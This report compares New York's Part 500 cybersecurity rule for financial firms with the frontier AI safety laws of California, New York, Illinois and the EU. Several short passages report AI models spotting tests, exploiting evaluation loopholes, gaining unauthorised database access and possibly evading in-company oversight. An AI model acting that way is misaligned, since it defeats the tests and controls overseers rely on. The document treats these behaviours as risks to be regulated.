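# Mandated safety programmes and designated officers for frontier AI developers

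## What is a mandated safety programme?

A mandated safety programme is the set of written policies, assigned people, tests, records and reports that a law requires a company to use to manage a risk. Other industries have had such programmes for decades. Since 1992, American companies that handle more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals have had to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify those procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. Rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require meat and poultry processors to run a similar programme against contamination. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes both programmes.

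Banks, insurers and other financial companies in New York must run a programme of this kind for cybersecurity under 23 NYCRR Part 500 (Part 500), which the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) enforces. DFS now also houses the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which implements the state's new law on the most capable AI models, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. One supervisor will therefore deal with both banks and AI companies, which raises the question of how far rules written for banks can work for the companies that train these models.

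### From training to release

The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and a "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Computing power is a useful measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

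The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In post-training, developers refine this raw model for particular uses, alternating between further training and tests until the results satisfy them. In the fourth stage they build the model into a product, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, and in the fifth they deploy it. In the last stage they monitor and update it for as long as people use it.

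A developer's own staff can use a model long before any customer sees it. In AGORA's copy, *California SB 53* (2025), the first of the state laws, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Internal use falls outside that definition, so the statute has to cover it separately.

Harm can arise at several points in a model's development and use, most of them out of public view. In training, a model can acquire a dangerous ability that nobody intended. The developer finds out only by testing, and the tests can miss it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. Developers then use their models internally, and outsiders know little about how they do so. California's lawmakers singled out the danger that a model working inside the company might get round the company's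 own oversight.

Theft of the weights is different because the damage is permanent. A stolen copy poses the same problems that the Report describes for models that developers publish for download. Nobody can recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and its new owner can run it unmonitored. Public use also leads to misuse. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and users can sometimes still extract harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

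Some of these dangers were hypothetical until recently. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that over the past year models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The timing of legally required tests also matters, because a test required only before public release comes too late for a model that employees have been using for months and does nothing to prevent the model's theft.

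### Three ways to write one duty

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by whether they apply to what a company does, what it plans or what results. A prescriptive rule states the specific steps a company must take. A management-based rule requires the company to plan for and manage a risk but lets it decide what the plan contains. An outcome-based rule sets the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it.

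The management-based kind is the least familiar, and food safety is a clear example. Government inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. Under the newer rules, each plant must chart its own production process, identify the points where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, and keep records showing that it stays within those limits. The regulations give examples of hazards and responses, but the plant chooses its own limits and procedures. It does not need the inspectors' approval before it starts, though they can find it in violation later.

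The table below applies the three forms to one duty, testing a frontier model before release. The wordings are illustrative and are not taken from any statute.

| Kind of rule | Possible wording | What the company decides | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | "At least 30 days before release, the developer shall run every test in Schedule A on the finished model and file the results with the supervisor." | Very little | Whether the results arrived on time and cover the whole schedule |
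| Management-based | "The developer shall write, publish and follow a procedure for finding out whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe." | Which tests to run, and which results should delay a release | Whether the procedure exists, and whether staff followed it |
| Outcome-based | "The developer shall not release a model that gives a novice material help in making a biological weapon." | Everything about the means, including whether to test at all | Whether the released model gives such help |

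Under the prescriptive version, the supervisor does the hard thinking, because it must write Schedule A and keep it up to date. Under the management-based version, the developer does it, and the inspector sees mostly paperwork. Although the outcome-based version looks the simplest, an inspector who wants to enforce it before anyone gets hurt needs a reliable test for "material help", which the rule doesn't provide.

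Actual requirements usually mix specific rules with open standards. Schuett and colleagues give an example of a specific rule that requires developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The rule specifies the act but leaves nearly everything else open, such as which capabilities count and how hard the testers must try. They also give a stricter example, which ties the evaluation to a set protocol. New York's law had a similar gap when the governor first signed it, though it has since been amended. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but did not quantify how much risk was unreasonable.

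Inconsistent terminology causes some confusion. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gives "command-and-control" as another name for prescriptive regulation and treats licensing as one form of it, and many writers say "performance-based" for outcome-based. Schuett and colleagues use only two categories, rules and principles, and place both management-based and outcome-based regulation under principles. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese also distinguishes rules aimed at one contributor to a problem from rules aimed at the problem as a whole. This distinction is useful for outcome-based rules, which can be as narrow as a maximum score on a named test or as broad as a general duty to cause no catastrophe.

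Most regimes, including Part 500, combine different kinds of requirement. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed prescriptive rules to be the main instrument, and they favour management-based regulation. They still accept prescriptive rules where good practice is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Schuett and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask how specific a whole regime should be, because the answer can differ between requirements.

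### The five elements

A programme like the one Part 500 mandates has five main requirements, and some may be easier to write as precise rules than others.

A designated officer is a named person whom a law makes responsible for running or certifying the programme. In January 2026, before New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act, a Mondaq analysis, *New York's RAISE Act*, listed designating senior personnel responsible for compliance among developers' expected duties.

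A bank's security programme includes penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is a capability evaluation, which checks whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Access control determines who may reach a system and what they may do there. It goes together with an audit trail, a set of records complete enough to reconstruct who or what did something in the system, and when. At a frontier developer, the model weights are the obvious thing to guard. Recording what AI agents do also matters more there than at most companies, because agents now carry out tasks with little human supervision.

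Notice to the supervisor means telling the authority promptly when something serious has happened. The state laws call these events "critical safety incidents", but their reporting deadlines already differ. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives 15 days for California and 72 hours for New York.

The remaining element, third-party oversight, has two meanings. In the AI debate it usually means that outsiders check the company. California's law, for example, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. In financial cybersecurity it more often means that the company checks its suppliers, since an intruder can enter a bank through a contractor's software. Frontier developers also have suppliers. Some rent computing power from specialised providers, and preparing training data can involve large amounts of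 outside labour. A rule could require either kind of check without the other, but the two cover different things. A security review of a rented data centre, for example, would not show whether the developer tested its model honestly.

### From promises to law

Frontier developers' safety programmes began as voluntary commitments, which several companies made to the White House in July 2023. Governments held the first summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that November, and companies made further commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Schuett and colleagues doubted at the time that self-regulation would suffice, because market pressure pushes developers to spend too little on safety and other people bear part of the harm when things go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier AI framework in 2025. In this document,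 a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, therefore requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. FPF's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar Illinois law that adds independent audits. The EU had passed its AI Act in May 2024, with duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose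 models. BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act begin on 2 August 2026. The US federal government moved in the opposite direction for a while, when President Trump rescinded the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023.

### Two questions in one

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it are largely management-based. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify companies' claims. Under rules in the style of Part 500, the regulation would specify some of that design instead. Whether this is a good idea depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a rule can state the duty precisely enough for an inspector to check compliance, and whether a company that complied would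 pose less risk.

A rule can be easy to check but fail to prevent the harm it targets, or reduce risk but be hard to check. Coglianese and Crum give the example of banning AI developers from using racial variables. An inspector could check for the variables, but the ban would not end discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from zip codes instead. The principle that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", which Schuett and colleagues use as an example, has the opposite problem. Obeying it would reduce risk more or less by definition, but no inspector could say with confidence whether a developer had obeyed it.

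Precise rules also encourage companies to do only what the wording requires. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars carried software that detected official tests and cut emissions during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a frontier model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation could produce the same kind of false pass without anyone at the developer intending it.

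## How does New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms work?

Part 500 took effect on 1 March 2017. It covers any business that needs a licence, charter or similar permission under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws, from large banks to small insurance brokers. Two trade associations, SIFMA and BPI (2023), credit DFS as the first state agency to issue cybersecurity rules for financial companies. In the original rule's introduction, which appears in Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500 and Final 23 NYCRR* (2017), DFS justified minimum standards "while not being overly prescriptive", so that each firm's programme could match its own risks and keep up with technology. Much of the current wording comes from the department's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (NYDFS, 2023), which made most of the duties more specific.

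A firm's size determines how much of the regulation applies to it. A firm is exempt from several of the most demanding sections, including those on the security officer, penetration testing and audit trails, if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in annual revenue, or less than $15 million in assets. DFS places extra duties on "Class A" companies, which have at least $20 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates' New York business, and whose group has more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue.

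### The programme and the risk assessment

Section 500.2 requires each firm to maintain a programme that protects its computer systems and the nonpublic information on them. The programme must identify risks, defend against intruders, detect attacks, respond to them, restore normal service and meet the firm's reporting duties. Section 500.3 also requires written policies on 15 subjects, from data retention to physical security. A senior officer or the board must approve these policies at least once a year.

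The firm's own risk assessment, required by section 500.9, determines how strong the defences must be, since neither section sets a level. The firm must review and update the assessment at least annually, and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes its cyber risk. It needs written criteria for rating threats and for judging whether its existing controls are adequate, and it must set out how it will mitigate or accept the risks it finds. Being able to accept risks gives firms considerable freedom, though DFS can ask to see the documents at any time.

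The phrase "based on the covered entity's risk assessment" recurs throughout Part 500. It usually marks a management-based duty.

### The security officer and the board

Under section 500.4, every firm without the small-firm exemption must designate a chief information security officer (CISO), a "qualified individual" who oversees the programme and enforces the security policy. An examiner can easily check that the firm has named someone, but must judge whether that person is qualified, because Part 500 lists no credentials. The CISO may work for an affiliate or an outside provider, but the firm remains responsible for compliance.

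At least once a year, the CISO must report in writing to the board, or an equivalent body, on the programme's effectiveness, material risks, any material attacks and plans for fixing serious weaknesses. The CISO must also tell the board or senior officers in good time about significant problems that arise between these reports. Board members must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with help from advisers if necessary, and must confirm that management has allocated enough resources.

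An earlier draft required the CISO to have adequate authority and the ability to direct sufficient resources. Two commenters objected that this would give the CISO a blank check, according to DFS's summary of the comments, quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023). The final text leaves that requirement out, so a CISO must answer for the programme without guaranteed control over its budget.

### Testing, records and access

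Section 500.5 requires firms to have a qualified internal or external party carry out a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside the boundaries of their systems. Part 500 doesn't specify how long the testers must spend or which attacks they must try, and it sets no pass mark. Firms must also run automated scans for known weaknesses, as often as their risk assessment indicates and promptly after any material change to their systems. They must then fix what they find in a "timely" way, starting with the most dangerous flaws.

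Section 500.6 requires a firm to be able to reconstruct its material financial transactions and to keep audit trails that help it detect and respond to attacks likely to cause material harm. Both duties apply "to the extent applicable" and according to the firm's risk assessment, so the firm largely decides what to log. The retention periods are fixed, but published versions of them conflict. The final 2017 text, as Arnold & Porter reproduce it, requires five years for transaction records and three years for the attack-related trails. *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.6* (2017), a copy of the codified section current to the end of 2024, gives five years for both. The 2023 amendment did not change this section. A firm that keeps all the records for five years satisfies either version.

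The rules on access are much more detailed. Section 500.7 refers to the risk assessment but also lists specific steps. Firms must give each user access only to the nonpublic information their job requires. They must restrict the number and use of privileged accounts, which can change security settings or add and remove other users. They must review all access at least once a year and promptly end a user's access when that person leaves. Section 500.12 requires anyone who uses any of the firm's systems to log in with multi-factor authentication, which means two kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical token. The CISO can approve an equally secure alternative in writing and must review it every year.

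Class A companies must also monitor what privileged users do, run a dedicated system to manage their access, and automatically block commonly used passwords. They need software that detects unusual activity on individual computers, and they must collect logs and security alerts centrally. They must also have the whole programme independently audited. The auditors can be the company's own employees if they are free from management's influence. How often they audit depends on the company's risk assessment, not on a schedule set by the regulation.

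### Suppliers

Section 500.11 is the most purely management-based part of the regulation. A firm must have a written policy for suppliers that can access its nonpublic information. The policy must cover how the firm identifies and rates these suppliers, what minimum security it requires of them, how it checks them before signing a contract and how it reassesses them later. It should also include guidelines on suppliers' encryption and login controls, and on how they will notify the firm of an attack. DFS sets no minimum security standard for suppliers and no interval for reassessing them. Part 500 also gives DFS no direct authority over most suppliers, so the requirements reach them only through their contracts with regulated firms.

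### Notice and certification

A firm must notify the superintendent, the head of DFS, as promptly as possible and within 72 hours of determining that a "cybersecurity incident" has occurred. An attack counts as an incident if the firm has to report it to another authority, if it is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of normal operations, or if it puts ransomware into a material part of the firm's systems. Attacks on affiliates and suppliers also count if they meet one of these tests. The firm must then keep DFS informed of important developments. If it makes an extortion payment, it must report the payment within 24 hours and explain within 30 days why the payment was necessary and what alternatives it considered.

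The 72 hours start when the firm determines that an incident has occurred, rather than when the attack happens. When DFS first proposed Part 500, some commenters also wanted a time limit for identifying a breach, according to DFS's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*. Neither the 2017 text nor the 2023 text includes one, so a firm with poor detection can take months to discover an intrusion and still meet the reporting deadline.

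By 15 April each year, the firm must also file one of two statements about the previous calendar year. It can certify that it "materially complied" with Part 500, or it can acknowledge that it did not, list the sections it failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO must both sign the statement. They need documents to support it, which the firm must keep for five years.

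### How DFS tightened the rule in 2023

DFS released its first draft of the changes in July 2022, revised the formal proposal in June 2023 and adopted the final text that November. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), the department said it made the changes because attackers had become more sophisticated, attacks had become easier to carry out, and more defences were available at a reasonable cost.

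| Duty | 2017 rule | Since the 2023 amendment | Kind of rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Periodic | At least annual | Prescriptive frequency, management-based content |
| Penetration test | Annual, unless the firm had effective continuous monitoring | Annual in every case | Prescriptive frequency, management-based content |
| Scans for weaknesses | Twice a year, with the same exception | As often as the risk assessment indicates | Mostly management-based |
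| Review of user access | Periodic | At least annual | Prescriptive |
| Multi-factor authentication | For logins from outside the network | For all users and systems | Prescriptive, with written exceptions |
| Supplier policy | Based on the risk assessment | Essentially the same | Management-based |
| Notice of an attack | 72 hours | 72 hours, with ransomware and extortion payments added | Prescriptive deadline, judgement about what is "material" |
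| Annual statement | Certification by 15 February, by the board's chair or a senior officer | Certification or admission by 15 April, by the top executive and the CISO | Prescriptive |

The change to penetration testing closed a wide gap, because the earlier duty looked annual on paper but was softer in practice. In December 2017, firms without continuous monitoring asked whether they had to complete a test by the following March. DFS answered that they needed a plan for testing "as appropriate" to their risks, according to Arnold & Porter's *New York DFS Publishes Additional Cybersecurity FAQs* (2017). For encryption and multi-factor authentication, DFS removed the reference to the risk assessment altogether, so a firm can no longer use its own assessment to justify doing without them.

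However, DFS dropped the fixed schedule for vulnerability scans and let each firm decide how often to run them. It seems to have prescribed measures that had become standard practice and left firms more freedom where the right approach varies between systems.

Firms had up to two years to adapt to the amendments. The new notice and certification duties applied after 30 days, and most other changes after 180 days, on 29 April 2024, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS finalizes cybersecurity rule amendments* (2023). The broader login rule and a new duty to keep a complete inventory of systems came last, so the full text has been in force only since November 2025.

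### Industry's objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, opposed the amendment unless DFS changed it substantially. Its broadest complaint was that detailed requirements encourage a "compliance mindset", in which leaders who have implemented the required controls may believe their firm is safe even after the threats have changed. The Chamber also cited a 2016 industry survey in which security officers' teams spent 40% of their time on compliance. DFS replied that Part 500 is still risk-based, that firms can tailor their compliance to the risks they face, and that the minimum requirements only guarantee a baseline. This reply addresses the charge of rigidity better than the worry about false confidence, because meeting a baseline can make leaders overconfident just as easily as meeting a long list of requirements.

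DFS and the Chamber also disagreed about reporting. DFS had proposed that firms report every time an intruder gained access to a privileged account. The Chamber predicted a large number of trivial notices and wanted firms to report only attacks that did material harm. In June 2023 DFS narrowed its definition of a privileged account but kept the reporting requirement, arguing that such access was important in itself. The final text omits this requirement. DFS rejected the Chamber's further suggestion that firms report only what a 2022 federal law on cyber incidents would require, because it considered the federal definition too narrow.

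The Chamber also doubted that firms would get much in return for their reports. It asked DFS to share anonymised warnings. DFS said it was exploring ways to do so but did not make this a requirement in the rule.

Some commenters argued that board members should not have to approve technical security policies every year. DFS rejected this argument in June 2023 because it considered board approval the most effective way to make directors aware of the risks. It later conceded this point too, and the final text allows a senior officer to approve the policies instead.

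DFS refused a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for firms that comply. It argued that outside technical standards change and are beyond its control. It also feared that if admitting non-compliance protected firms from penalties, many would file admissions just to be safe. The Chamber pointed out, fairly, that the second argument concerns firms that break the rule, while the Chamber wanted protection for those that follow it. When setting a penalty under the final text, the superintendent must at least consider how far a firm's policies match recognised national frameworks.

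### One insurer's year

A hypothetical insurer has 3,000 employees and $900 million in revenue, which makes it a Class A company. In January, its security team updates the risk assessment. The company has just moved its claims system to an outside provider, so the team rates that provider as high-risk and decides to scan the connected systems every week. A senior officer approves the revised policies in February. By 15 April, the chief executive and the CISO file the statement for the previous year. That deadline is the only date in the annual cycle that DFS fixes.

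In May an outside company tries to break into the insurer's systems, first from the internet and then with the access of an ordinary employee. It finds a dozen flaws. Part 500 requires only "timely" repair, so the insurer gives itself two weeks to fix the worst three and three months for the rest. In July managers review who has access to what and find 40 working accounts that belong to former employees. They close the accounts, but the insurer has already broken the requirement to end access promptly after a departure.

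Ransomware hits the claims provider in September. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the CISO determines that the attack is likely to cause material harm to the insurer's claims business. The insurer must notify DFS by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if nobody yet knows how the attackers got in. If the insurer pays a ransom, it must also report the payment to DFS within 24 hours.

In the autumn the insurer trains all its staff, tests its response plan with everyone critical to carrying it out, and checks that it can restore its data from backups. Part 500 requires all three at least once a year. In December the CISO reports to the board on the attack, the penetration test and the forgotten accounts.

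The hardest decision comes the following spring, when the chief executive and the CISO must judge whether 40 open accounts mean that the insurer failed to comply "materially", a word that Part 500 does not define. If they certify compliance and DFS later disagrees, the insurer may have filed a false certification. If they admit the failure, they give DFS a signed description of it and get no protection from a penalty. Data Protection Report quotes DFS's statement that firms may certify if they "materially complied", and a few minor lapses need not prevent that.

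### Enforcement

Security company NCC Group's *NYDFS NYCRR Part 500* counts 27 firms that have settled with DFS over Part 500 since 2021, for a total of more than $144 million. The total is NCC Group's own unofficial tally. The most common causes on its list are missing multi-factor authentication, late reports, false certifications and poor risk assessments. The insurer GEICO paid $9.75 million over failures under four sections of the rule.

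On 14 August 2025, Healthplex, an insurance agent and claims adjuster, agreed to pay $2 million in a settlement with DFS. An attacker had used a phishing message to get into an employee's email account, according to Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs*. The account held more than 100,000 emails with sensitive information. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* lists two of the violations: Healthplex had no multi-factor authentication on its web email, contrary to section 500.12(b), and no policy for deleting old data there, contrary to section 500.13. It also took more than four months to report the attack to DFS, although section 500.17(a) required it to do so within 72 hours (Willkie 2025). An investigator can confirm failures such as missing authentication and late reporting by checking login settings and dates.

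In a smaller case, DFS enforced a vaguer duty, the requirement in section 500.9(a) that a firm's risk assessment be sufficient to inform the design of its security programme. On 5 August 2026 it announced a $250,000 settlement with Order Express, a money transmitter, after a ransomware attack in September 2022 encrypted just over half of the company's servers. DFS found that the company's risk assessment did not meet the requirement, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). Order Express qualified for the small-firm exemption, but Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) explains that exempt firms must still assess their risks and report attacks. DFS can therefore penalise a firm for the quality of a management-based document as well as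 for its absence, although it is much easier to judge an assessment inadequate after a damaging attack.

At the end of April 2026, DFS also announced a $2.25 million settlement with two Delta Dental insurance companies over a 2023 breach involving MOVEit, a file-transfer tool. DFS concluded that inadequate incident response procedures "may have contributed" to the breach, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* (2026) reports that DFS also alleged failures to meet the reporting requirements.

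All three cases began with a breach, so they show little about firms with weak programmes that were not attacked, or about attacks that good programmes stopped. The cases also moved slowly. Order Express settled almost four years after its attack, and the Delta Dental companies almost three years after theirs. A firm can correct its login settings in the meantime, but the penalty comes too late to limit the damage from the attack.

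### Frontier models and the letters of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 DFS sent two letters to the firms it regulates. In one, it warned CISOs about frontier models that make it faster and easier to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In the other, it listed measures for any period of heightened cyber threat, whether the cause is a new technology or a geopolitical event. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models had recently shown they could find decades-old flaws and write working attacks far faster than people can. DFS noted that some of these models were not yet broadly available and urged firms to prepare before they were.

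The letters created no new legal requirements. In 2023, DFS had declined to add a separate section on AI to Part 500 because it expected firms to cover AI in their ordinary risk assessments. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) explains how the existing rules cover the new threat. Section 500.9(a) requires a firm to update its risk assessment when technology materially changes its risk, and section 500.2(b) requires the firm to base its programme on that assessment. Because DFS identified frontier models as such a change, it could expect firms to revise their defences under the existing regulation.

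The advice follows firms' existing duties. DFS said firms should consider shortening their deadlines for fixing known flaws (section 500.5) and adding human review of AI-written code before using it (section 500.8, on secure software). They should also map the suppliers they depend on and agree with the critical ones how to handle serious vulnerabilities (section 500.11). DFS also recommended checking that logs and alerts can cope with faster attacks, and testing recovery plans.

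These are recommendations, but firms have good reason to take them seriously. Sidley notes that DFS has cited earlier industry letters in its Part 500 settlements. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to check whether a firm's latest risk assessment covers AI-driven attacks and whether the firm has shortened its repair deadlines. Data Protection Report advises firms to record why they adopt or reject each measure, since an undocumented refusal is harder to defend. Such guidance lets DFS react quickly, but it leaves firms less certain about what the law requires, because some of the measures exceed Part 500's explicit minimum.

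The regulation's fixed numbers stayed the same, so one penetration test a year still satisfies section 500.5, however quickly attackers' tools improve between tests. A firm has to identify any need for more frequent tests in its own risk assessment.

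## What do the frontier AI laws require so far?

Four regimes now place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable models: laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the EU's AI Act. The state laws set almost no minimum safety measures, whereas Part 500 requires an annual penetration test. They instead require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU's law requires certain measures, including model evaluations, but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice.

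The state columns in the table below draw mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones only | The same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
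| Core duty | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, within DFS | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Attorney General; the emergency agency for registration | European Commission |
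| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### One template, three states

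The state laws are similar by design. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the legislature's version of the RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois then adopted the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models in these states as everywhere else.

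All three laws are about "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

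This definition sets a high threshold. It would exclude the risk of a model, acting alone, breaking into a payment network and causing $400 million in damage, so a framework could comply without addressing that risk.

A company that only uses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, so neither Act would let the Attorney General fine a start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold, earned less than $500 million a year and ignored its reporting duties.

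### A rulebook the developer writes for itself

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects. For example, it must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights and manages the risk that a model working inside the company gets round oversight. The company decides what to write on each subject without needing anyone's approval, and no official has to read the framework before it takes effect.

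Once the company publishes its framework, it has to follow it. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological-weapons risk before release. If the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken the law, even though no statute requires the test from developers that haven't promised it.

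The developer can also change the promise. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but the Acts set no standard for the justification. They also don't make clear which version binds the company between the change and its publication. A developer could argue that it may drop the outside test, release the model the next day and publish the change up to 30 days after making it.

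This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less. National Law Review advises developers to make sure their public commitments match their testing and release practices, which a company can do by improving the practices or loosening the commitments. Publicity partly offsets this incentive, because a company that weakens its framework has to explain itself in public.

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for much the same reason. This argument seems right for thresholds and capability tests, where methods are still changing. It is less persuasive for ordinary security, such as the multi-factor authentication that DFS requires of banks, because frontier developers' staff log in to computers much as bank staff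 do.

Most of the precise requirements in the state laws concern documents. Large developers must review the framework at least once a year and summarise their risk assessments in each new model's transparency report. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they agree a different schedule. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years. An official can check most of this by looking at dates. Checking whether a threshold is sensible is much harder, and the Acts don't require anyone in government to do so.

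Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that New York and California require as identical. However, New York's wording is slightly more demanding than that of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while Illinois requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York's Attorney General might therefore find it easier to challenge a vague framework.

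California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations, but New York's Act does not. This protection matters because employees are often the only people who can see that a company has stopped following the framework it wrote for itself.

### The EU's route

EU law specifies more of the duties itself, so they apply even if a company has promised nothing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

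The Code of Practice, which the Commission received from independent experts and published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail that words such as "adequate" leave open. Providers that follow the Code can rely on it to show compliance, while those that decline to sign must show compliance some other way. *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) reports that dozens of developers, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, chose to adhere to the Code. Gounardes and Bores, both New York legislators, cited this as proof that their own bill, the RAISE Act, was workable.

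The Code's safety chapter shares much of the American design, because each signatory writes its own framework and sets its own risk levels. The main difference is that signatories send the framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Commission can demand further information, evaluate a model itself, and call on its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

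The EU's possible fines are also much larger than New York's. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $300 million. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, less than a third of what the insurer GEICO paid to settle with DFS under Part 500. The Attorney General could allege several violations at once, but the RAISE Act does not specify how to count them.

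### The five elements compared

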